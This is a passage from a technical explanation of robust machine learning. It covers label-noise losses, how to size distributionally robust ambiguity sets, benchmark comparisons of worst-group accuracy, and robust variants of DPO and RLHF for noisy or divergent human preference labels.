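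Suppose a picture is labelled "cat", but the network gives "dog" 80%, "cat" 15% and all other classes 5%. The cross-entropy loss is 1.90. With α = 5% and β above 80%, only "cat" is fully plausible, and the loss is the KL divergence from the network's prediction to the nearest distribution that gives "cat" at least 95%, which is 1.61. If β is 75%, "dog" becomes plausible too. The prediction already gives the two classes 95% between them, so the loss is zero and the example no longer trains the network to predict "cat".

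The method relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so early predictions are often right about mislabelled pictures. The recorded label stays in the set as an option and can regain influence if the prediction changes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels changed at random. SOP is a more complex method that stores extra parameters for every training example.

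| Labels randomised | Cross-entropy | Best other robust loss | Data ambiguation | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| 75% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 48.1% | 76.2% |

At 75% label noise, data ambiguation's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. When so many labels are wrong, the network's early predictions are probably unreliable. Data ambiguation raised accuracy from 64.9% to 82.9% on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, and from 68.0% to 71.4% on Clothing1M.

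Optimism has the opposite weakness to DRO, because it can ignore correct labels. A network that relies on backgrounds may give a waterbird over land a 90% chance of being a landbird. If β is 75%, both classes count as plausible, and with only two classes the set then contains every possible distribution. The loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from the correct label. Group DRO would give the same picture extra weight, even if the label were wrong.

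Lienen and Hüllermeier suggest using epistemic uncertainty to decide when to trust a prediction, but a network can be confidently wrong about a kind of case it has rarely seen. A person who re-examines the picture can usually tell whether the label or the prediction is wrong. In the example with 100 records, checking the five with the highest losses would find every wrong label. The clinic could not estimate its noise rate from those five checks, however, because it would have chosen the records for their high losses.

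## How much uncertainty should be guarded against, and at what cost?

Users of every robust method have to choose a number that sets how much uncertainty to guard against. A clinic that trains for the worst-case class proportions has to decide how far the proportions might move, and one that discards suspicious records has to decide how many to discard. If the ambiguity set, meaning the set of distributions the method guards against, is too small, the true distribution may lie outside it. If it is too large, the clinic accepts extra mistakes now to guard against populations it may never see.

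### Sampling error and later change

An ambiguity set can allow for sampling error, which arises because 1,000 patients never exactly match the population they were drawn from. It can also allow for a change in the population between training and use. More records from the same hospital reduce sampling error, so a set that covers only sampling error can shrink as they accumulate. But they give little information about how different next year's patients will be, so they don't justify shrinking a set that covers change.

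*Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) describes the usual statistical approach of tuning the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. This is simple for class proportions. With K classes and n records, 2n times the KL divergence between the observed and true proportions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With two classes, a set of radius 1.92/n therefore contains the true proportions about 95% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the set contains shares from 8.2% to 11.9%. With a million records and the same observed share, the range narrows to 9.94% to 10.06%.

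A KL ball around individual training examples needs a different calibration, because it excludes every unseen input and so usually cannot contain the true distribution. The aim instead is for the worst-case risk to be at least as high as the true risk. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review a result by Duchi and colleagues that makes this possible. For a small KL radius r, the worst-case risk is approximately

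average loss + √(2r) × standard deviation of the losses.

At r = 1.92/n, the added term is 1.96 standard errors, so the worst-case risk is roughly the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If classifier A from the earlier comparison misclassifies 7.5% of 1,000 patients, this limit is about 9.1%.

Wasserstein balls can contain unseen inputs, but their radius may shrink very slowly as the dataset grows. In the general guarantee that Li and colleagues cite, the radius is proportional to n^(−1/d) for n records with d > 2 dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many records. For linear models and some other structured problems, a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough, so halving it takes four times as many.

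All these radii go to zero as the sample grows. Li and colleagues conclude that such sets protect against overfitting rather than against a substantial change in the population. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) points out that the radius must be large enough for the set to contain the new distribution if it is to protect against such a change.

Li and colleagues also derive a bound on a classifier's excess risk after a shift. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the bound has the form

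L × (distance from the ball to the new distribution) + penalty(r) + remainder,

where L limits how fast the loss can change and the remainder does not depend on r. Enlarging the ball reduces the first term until the ball reaches the new distribution. After that, it only increases the penalty. The best radius therefore depends on how far the population will move, which the training data do not reveal.

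If the clinic knows the size of the shift but not its direction, it can use that size as the radius. Li and colleagues find that *robust satisficing* can have the better bound if the clinic knows the direction but may greatly underestimate the size. In this method, the user sets an acceptable loss, and training makes any excess over it grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training distribution. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they do not prove that either method will make fewer mistakes in a particular clinic.

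### What a radius means in patients

Few doctors could say whether a KL radius should be 0.04 or 0.15, but they can judge the class proportions that it allows. If a share p of training patients are ill, the ball contains every share q for which

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ r.

The table applies this to the clinic that flags patients by a blood marker, where 10% of the patients in the training data are ill. For each radius, it gives the threshold with the lowest worst-case error. The last column is for the ordinary threshold of 2.41, which is best when 10% of patients are ill.

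| KL radius | Shares allowed | Robust threshold | Error at 10% ill | Error at the highest share | Ordinary threshold's error at the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% only | 2.41 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.044 | 2.4% to 20% | 2.04 | 6.9% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| 0.154 | 0% to 30% | 1.76 | 8.1% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| 0.511 | 0% to 50% | 1.24 | 13.2% | 23.0% | 29.5% |

Guarding against a share of 20% raises the error by 0.4 points if the share stays at 10%, and lowers it by about 0.5 points if the share rises to 20%. For guarding against 50%, the corresponding figures are 6.7 and 6.5 points. In each row, the increase is close to the reduction. If the only possibilities were 10% and the highest share guarded against, robust training would lower the expected error only if the higher share were at least about as likely as 10%. A clinic that thinks a large rise is unlikely could still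 choose robust training, but its expected error would be higher.

The change that a radius allows depends on the starting share. A radius of 0.044 lets a share of 1% rise to about 5%, and a share of 50% rise to about 65%. This radius is far larger than sampling error usually requires, since 1.92/n equals 0.044 for a sample of only about 43 patients.

Classifier A has a lower worst-case error than classifier B until the radius reaches 0.311, above which B is better. A radius of 0.311 allows 40% of patients to be ill.

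### Choosing the size

Experts can give limits as shares of patients, without converting them from a radius. But the result depends on the most extreme share they consider possible, which is the one they are least likely to have seen.

Records from other hospitals make the choice of an upper limit on the share of ill patients less arbitrary. If a new hospital is like a random draw from the same population of hospitals as k earlier ones, the chance that its share is higher than all of theirs is 1/(k + 1). With five earlier hospitals, an upper limit set at their highest share would be too low one time in six. Reducing that to one time in 20 takes 19 earlier hospitals.

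The past variation also has to be of the same kind as the shift the model will face. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues studied a classifier that uses census data to predict whether people have public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2017 in New York, but by 16.5 points when they trained it on data from Nebraska and applied it to data from Louisiana. A team that had measured only changes over time would have been badly prepared for a move to another state.

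Data from unlabelled patients at the new clinic can rule out many of the remaining possibilities. If A flags 15% of 1,000 new patients, and illness looks the same as before, the earlier estimate puts the share of ill patients between about 12% and 19%. That range is much narrower than an expert's range of 5% to 50% and lies entirely below the 40% at which B becomes the better choice.

The restricted Wasserstein ball of Frogner and colleagues, described earlier, uses unlabelled data in a similar way. In their experiments, they made the ball around a labelled sample just large enough to contain the full data set. On all but one data set, the plain ball guaranteed nothing better than predicting 50% for every example, even with 1,000 labels. The restricted ball gave informative guarantees on every data set. In practice, they suggest using the largest radius at which the classifier remains reasonably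 confident, for example with a median confidence of 70% on unlabelled inputs.

In these experiments, the labelled sample came from the same population as the test data, so the ball only had to cover sampling error. One version of the method also estimated the limits on class proportions from the training labels. A clinic whose class proportions had changed would need limits from another source, because the estimated limits could exclude the new proportions.

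The clinic could also choose a radius by simulating shifts. It could reweight held-out records so that 5%, 20% or 50% of patients are ill, then compare the errors of classifiers trained with different radii. Ordinary cross-validation does not test such shifts, because its held-out records come from the training population. The radius with the best predictions can also be far too small for the ball to contain the true distribution, as the earlier breast-cancer example showed.

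*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead chooses the radius by checking how often the worst-case loss covers the actual average loss in batches of data. This tests the guarantee directly, but only for the kinds of batches available. Covering a batch's average loss also doesn't guarantee that the ambiguity set contains the distribution itself, as the paper notes.

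Simulated shifts can be far more severe than those a classifier will encounter in use. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained classifiers on census records with every level of education equally common, then tested them on the original mix. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of only 55%, and 8% on the worst group. Tuning a method on such a shift could give its users more protection than they need and raise the average error.

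### Outside the set

A guarantee covers only the distributions in the uncertainty set. At Duke, the breast-lesion classifier had a 43% error rate on its worse class, so a change in class proportions alone could not have raised its overall error above 43%. Its overall error at Emory was 64%. Even a guarantee covering all possible class proportions would have failed there, because the false-alarm rate itself had changed.

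Guarding against a set of distributions can also reduce error on distributions outside it. If the blood-marker clinic guards against shares up to 20% and the share rises to 30%, its error is 16.7%, compared with 18.0% for the ordinary threshold and 16.3% for the best one. But this benefit depends on the shift being of the expected kind. Frogner and colleagues found that a classifier trained with the plain Wasserstein method performed poorly on some distributions only slightly outside the ball.

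### Worst-group accuracy in real data

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called SubpopBench to compare 20 training methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. They trained more than 10,000 models and mainly measured accuracy on the group where a model did worst, such as patients of one sex with a particular diagnosis. By their count, the earlier WILDS benchmark (2021) had evaluated only four methods.

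The table shows results for methods trained and tuned without group labels. Without these labels, Group DRO treats each class as a group, which makes it a minimax method for unknown class proportions. CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and CXRMultisite are collections of chest X-rays, and the task in MIMICNotes is to use clinical notes to predict deaths.

| Training | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | CXRMultisite | MIMICNotes | Average of all 12 |
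|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.7% | 68.6% | 50.1% | 80.4% | 59.9% |
| CVaR | 50.2% | 68.0% | 50.2% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Group DRO, by class | 74.7% | 67.4% | 59.2% | 83.7% | 64.5% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 74.3% | 67.5% | 55.0% | 82.6% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary, then a rebalanced final layer | 74.6% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 83.4% | 66.1% |

Group DRO was 4.6 points better than ordinary training on average, but only 0.2 points better than drawing equal numbers of examples from each class. Most of its gain over ordinary training came from CheXpert. On the other 11 data sets, it was 2.0 points better on average, and ordinary training did better on five. CVaR, which reweights individual examples, was worse than ordinary training on average.

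Yang and colleagues found consistent improvements where classes were unequal in size or where a misleading cue was associated with the label. They found little improvement where some groups were merely rare, and none where the test data contained groups absent from training. The last result is expected of methods that only reweight existing groups, because reweighting cannot add a missing group.

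They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest value across the classes. Classifiers A and B show why. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, A flags 115, of whom about 61% are ill. B finds 15 more of the ill patients but flags 220 people, of whom only about 39% are ill. A hospital that compared only the accuracy on each class would not see that B sends about 90 more healthy patients for further tests.

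### How tuning can produce a gain

Training with different settings and stopping points produces many models to choose from. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy different selection rules lose, compared with always picking the model with the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Rule for choosing when to stop | Points lost on CheXpert | Average points lost on six data sets |
|---|---|---|
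| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest average accuracy over classes | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 30.9 | 15.0 |

If a researcher selects the robust model by worst-group accuracy and the ordinary model by overall accuracy, the robust model could come out more than ten points ahead even if the two training objectives were equally good. SubpopBench avoids this problem by applying the same selection rule to every method.

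Using the same rule does not completely remove the effect when the rule relies on group labels, because these labels show which groups will be scored in the test, and a method with more settings can make more use of that information. The method's gain is real for users who have such labels, but others should not expect the same improvement. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and performed almost as well here.

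### Moving to another place

Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods on shifts between states, cities and years in a benchmark called WhyShift, using more than 86,000 combinations of methods and settings. The table shows how much accuracy boosted decision trees lost on six natural shifts, and how much of that loss the researchers attributed to changes in P(y | x), the probability of each class for a given input.

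| Prediction | Change | Accuracy lost | Part due to P(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
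| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Label shift also changes P(y | x), so these figures do not show how much of the loss a correction for class proportions could recover. For Puerto Rico, there is evidence of another cause. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the inputs, the loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The original data lacked this variable, which affected income differently in California and Puerto Rico, and reweighting the Californian records could not have supplied it. Adding it made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota.

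DRO was competitive on three of the benchmark's seven shifts and did worse on the other four. Boosted trees and similar methods were competitive on six, but they lost as much accuracy on the shifted data as the other methods did, so their advantage probably came from fitting the original data better. Rebalancing the classes or groups did not clearly improve the tree models it was applied to.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the DRO methods used small neural networks and the rebalancing methods used trees. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also builds its DRO models on neural networks and includes boosted trees as baselines. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a revision of the WhyShift study, reports that robust methods were no better than ordinary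 ones overall, and that model type and tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

Labelled data from the new place helped more. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on labelled Puerto Rican data notably improved DRO on the Puerto Rico task and also improved tree methods, whereas the results of three ways of tuning on Californian data differed little. Adding 250 labelled examples to the training data also helped, especially those from the kinds of people for whom P(y | x) had changed most. A clinic that can diagnose a few hundred of its own patients may therefore gain more from doing so than from using a more elaborate ambiguity set.

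### A recent result in favour of DRO

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its method, DR-TFM, starts from TabPFN, a network that was pre-trained on artificial tables and classifies a new case by comparing it with labelled examples in its input. DR-TFM retrains 0.016% of the network's parameters, which affect how much weight each labelled example gets. One version groups similar examples within each class and minimises the loss of the worst group. Another considers mixtures of the predictions that TabPFN makes from different subsets of the data. Neither version uses true group labels, even for tuning.

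The table shows average accuracy over groups, then accuracy on the worst group. The income columns use census data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

| Method | Five benchmarks | Income, same state | Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.9% / 46.0% | 79.1% / 66.1% | 78.2% / 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% / 47.9% | 79.6% / 66.8% | 78.2% / 64.2% |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% / 48.0% | 79.8% / 67.5% | 78.1% / 64.3% |
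| DR-TFM, worst estimated group | 79.3% / 72.6% | 79.2% / 71.1% | 78.5% / 68.3% |
| DR-TFM, mixtures of predictions | 79.1% / 69.3% | 80.0% / 71.2% | 79.2% / 71.9% |

The objective itself mattered here. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same parameters with the ordinary and the robust objective, the robust one had higher worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks by 21 to 25 points, whichever part of the network they retrained. This does not contradict the WhyShift results, which mainly compare accuracy over the whole new population, because a method can help the worst group a great deal without changing overall accuracy much.

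The group averages give every group equal weight, however rare it is, so their increase does not rule out a loss of overall accuracy. Similarly, classifier B beats A when ill and healthy patients count equally, but not in a clinic where only 10% are ill. In the earlier image and text experiments, which weighted groups or classes differently, worst-case training often lowered average accuracy by several points.

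Class balancing may also explain part of the gain. Each estimated group contains examples of only one class, so training for the worst group can give a rare class more weight. The main comparisons do not include a class-balanced version of TabPFN, so they do not show how much the groups add beyond class balancing.

The gains were also smaller and less consistent on the income data. For people in Massachusetts, training for the worst estimated group lowered accuracy on the worst true group from 77.0% to 70.9%, and average accuracy across groups from 83.0% to 80.0%. In Michigan, the Massachusetts classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 71.9% for TabPFN without retraining.

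## How do these methods apply to human preference labels for language models?

Chatbots run on language models, which assign a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. After training a model on ordinary text, developers usually adjust these probabilities using people's judgements. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer, which gives a *preference label*. Predicting this label is a two-class problem. Like a clerk's record in the clinic, the label may be wrong, or may come from people unlike those who will use the system. It differs from a diagnosis in that it may have no single correct value.

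### From choices to a trained model

The usual model of such choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer a has a reward r(a), and

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a network called a *reward model* to predict the labels. Its loss on each pair is the logistic loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). They then train the language model to maximize its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which is the model they started with. This objective is highest when the probability π(a) of each answer a is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β), where π_ref(a) is the answer's probability under the reference model.

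*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can train the language model directly with the loss

L(a, b) = −log σ(β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β·log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]),

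where a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one.

### Three explanations of a split vote

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Suppose many people compare a brief answer with a detailed one, and 70% of the labels favour the brief one. At least three things could explain this split.

- *Chance variation*: each person would choose the brief answer on 70% of occasions.
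- *Recording error*: everyone prefers the brief answer, but 30% of the labels are wrong because people misread the answers or clicked the wrong button.
- *Lasting differences*: 70% of people always prefer the brief answer, and 30% always prefer the detailed one.

The Bradley–Terry model fits all three with the same reward gap, 0.85. Two different people would also agree 58% of the time in every case, so measuring agreement between people can't distinguish the explanations. Asking the same person twice would help, because the two labels would always match if the differences between people were lasting, and match only 58% of the time otherwise.

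Chance variation and recording error are harder to separate. *PORT* (2026) models mistakes that are more common when two answers have nearly equal rewards, with a flip probability of 1 − σ(α × reward gap). If people always prefer the answer with the higher reward, labels with these mistakes follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with every reward multiplied by α. People who make no mistakes but vary in their choices can produce labels with the same distribution.

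Lasting differences in preference can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on what the developer can find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce. For a chatbot, that experiment may be as simple as asking whether the user wants a short answer.

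Published agreement rates do not distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that new labels, made by people working with language models, matched the original human labels 87% of the time in one comparison and 77% in another. If both sets of labels had independent errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 7% in the first case and 13% in the second. But the same agreement rates would arise without any errors if about 7% or 13% of people had different tastes from the rest. The 87% and 77% figures also do not measure agreement between two people working alone.

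### When a difference in taste counts as noise

Suppose the 70% split reflects lasting differences in preference, but a developer treats the minority's labels as errors. Correcting for a flip rate of 10% raises the estimated share that prefers the brief answer to (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%. Correcting for 30% raises it to 100%, and the minority's preference disappears. A majority vote would also record the brief answer as simply better. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority label, and filter out or down-weight the pairs on which people disagree most.

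Training favours the majority even without any correction. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 1, the best model produces them in the ratio 70 to 30. At β = 0.1, a value used in several of the experiments below, the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

The view most labellers hold may also be a minority view among users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing labellers who reflect the target population, but cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds after 2022. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which majority voting under-represented some social groups.

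Keeping every disagreement is also risky, because some labels are mistakes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes methods, dating back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, that estimate each labeller's reliability to recover one true label. These methods suit questions with a correct answer, but the paper cites evidence that disagreement on subjective questions is reproducible and reflects real differences in interpretation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the further problem that some labels may express no real preference, which would leave nothing to recover.

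### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume recording error of the simplest kind, in which every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped. Their robust DPO uses the loss

[(1 − ε)·L(preferred, rejected) − ε·L(rejected, preferred)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the earlier unbiased loss correction with equal noise rates.

If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, DPO pushes the model towards that choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the push fades as p approaches 1. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this factor, which is 0.125 when ε is 10% and 2 when it is 40%. *Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, instead adds the two losses with weights 1 − ε and ε. This subtracts ε from the factor, so the push falls to zero at p = 1 − ε.

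Robust DPO's loss has no lower limit, and training keeps increasing the model's preference for the response labeled as better, even when the label is wrong. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues argue that these updates go in the right direction on average because fewer than half the labels are flipped. By their bounds, if a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO would need without noise. It needs 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

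In their main experiment, GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, had to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive. A sentiment classifier judged the reviews, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. The table shows the classifier's average score for the finished reviews, where 1 is close to the maximum. The last column is for RLHF with a separate reward model.

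| Training | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered most or all of the lost score, but the test matched its assumptions exactly. The researchers knew ε, every pair was equally likely to be flipped, and a single judge produced all the labels. They also removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which people would be most likely to disagree about.

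They then used Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, without flipping any labels themselves. Of the four values of ε they tried, 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7b as the language model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO raised the starting model's win rate against the answers people had preferred by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. This does not show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because a loss that changes the model more strongly in response to each label might help for other reasons. If people disagree because their tastes differ, the correction favours the majority.

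### Two KL methods that pull in opposite directions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also want to resist flipped labels, but without estimating ε. Their method, Dr. DPO, starts from a KL set around the training pairs and minimises

−β′·log E[exp(−L/β′)].

They choose the distribution that makes the recorded labels most likely, so the formula represents the lowest loss over nearby distributions, although they describe it as optimising for the worst case, which would be the highest loss. The formula gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−L/β′), which equals p raised to the power 1/β′, where L is the pair's loss and p is the probability the model gives its recorded label. At the default β′ = 1, a pair whose label the model considers 90% likely gets nine times the weight of one whose label it considers 10% likely.

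At β′ = 1, minimising this loss over a whole data set is the same as minimising the average of 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error. Dr. DPO therefore tolerates random label flips as mean absolute error does, but it also shares that loss's weakness of predicting certainty when the true chance is 70%.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) instead want a model that still works when users' preferences differ from the labellers'. Their KLDPO method uses the usual worst-case weights for a KL ball, proportional to exp(L/τ), so the pairs that the model predicts worst get the most weight. Their second method, WDPO, replaces the KL ball with a Wasserstein ball, which they approximate by penalising sharp changes in the loss.

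The table shows what each method would learn from the 70% split, given plenty of labels and a model flexible enough to fit them.

| Method | Learned chance of preferring the brief answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | 70% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 10% | 66% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 10% | 75% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 84% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 52% |

When 30% of the labels disagree with the rest, Dr. DPO learns only the majority preference, while KLDPO treats the two groups almost equally. If the minority labels are mistakes, Dr. DPO's result is correct and KLDPO shows almost no preference for the right answer. But if those labels come from people who want detailed answers, Dr. DPO ignores a real preference that KLDPO takes into account.

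Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on the Anthropic data with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, after flipping up to 40% of the training labels. Accuracy in the table is the share of human test labels that the trained model predicts correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen.

| Training | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
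|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate in every column, but its lead over DPO grew only from 2.6 points without flips to 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped. Wu and colleagues interpret the lead without flips as a sign that the original labels contain noise. It could equally come from differences in taste, or from some other effect of the new loss on training. The win rates are harder to trust. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, which better resistance to noise cannot explain. Robust DPO also had a lower win rate than DPO without flips, the reverse of what Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found on the same data with other models.

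Xu and colleagues used no human labels for their preference training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the original mixture but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed steadier.

In another, a reward model scored ten answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. After training on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75 with KLDPO and 0.62 with DPO on a test of following instructions. With KLDPO, it also scored higher on a mathematics test (0.22 versus 0.03) but lower on a test of multi-step reasoning (0.36 versus 0.44). These tests measure ability, so they provide little evidence about how either method handles a change in what users prefer.

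KLDPO got the higher instruction score with τ = 0.01. At that setting, a pair whose loss is only 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a single mislabelled pair could dominate an update. Such mistakes are unlikely when each pair consists of the best and worst of ten answers, but people often have to compare answers of similar quality. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that preference labels can also be systematically wrong. Under the bounds that Xu and colleagues prove, halving the error in the model's parameters takes 16 times as many labels with their methods and four times as many with DPO, although a better proof might narrow the difference.

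A more recent method limits how far any one label can change. Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, study rankings of several answers and put a total variation ball around each ranking. The worst ranking lists the answers from the lowest current score to the highest, so the algorithm does not have to search every possible order. They report better results under noise and little loss with clean labels. With two answers and a radius of 0.1, the method would turn the 70% split into 63%, which weakens the majority's preference without reversing it.

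### Training for the worst-served group

Developers who know each labeller's group do not have to guess from a high loss whether a label is a mistake or a minority view. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to preference labels. Its algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses, much as the minimax methods do for class proportions, and scales its updates so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

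They also put the group's name or description in the prompt. Suppose two groups always want opposite answers. Without group information, a model must make the same prediction for both, and it minimizes the worst-group loss by predicting 50% for each answer, even if one group is far larger. If the prompt identifies the group, the model can predict both groups' answers correctly, and worst-group training only has to keep it from fitting a small or hard-to-learn group poorly. However, the chatbot then needs the same information about its users.

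In simulations with two groups of equal size but different patterns of preference, weighting examples by group size had no effect, but the worst-group method still reduced the highest group loss. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They flipped no labels, so the disagreement between countries was genuine. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss because DPO tends to make the winning answer certain. Over five runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country than ordinary training, and a smaller gap between countries.

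But the training pairs preserved only part of the disagreement. In each pair, a country's most popular option was labeled as preferred to another option drawn at random. If 55% of people in a country chose an option, every training label from that country for that question favored it. The method therefore protected each country's majority from being outweighed by other countries' majorities, but it didn't protect minorities within a country. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn.
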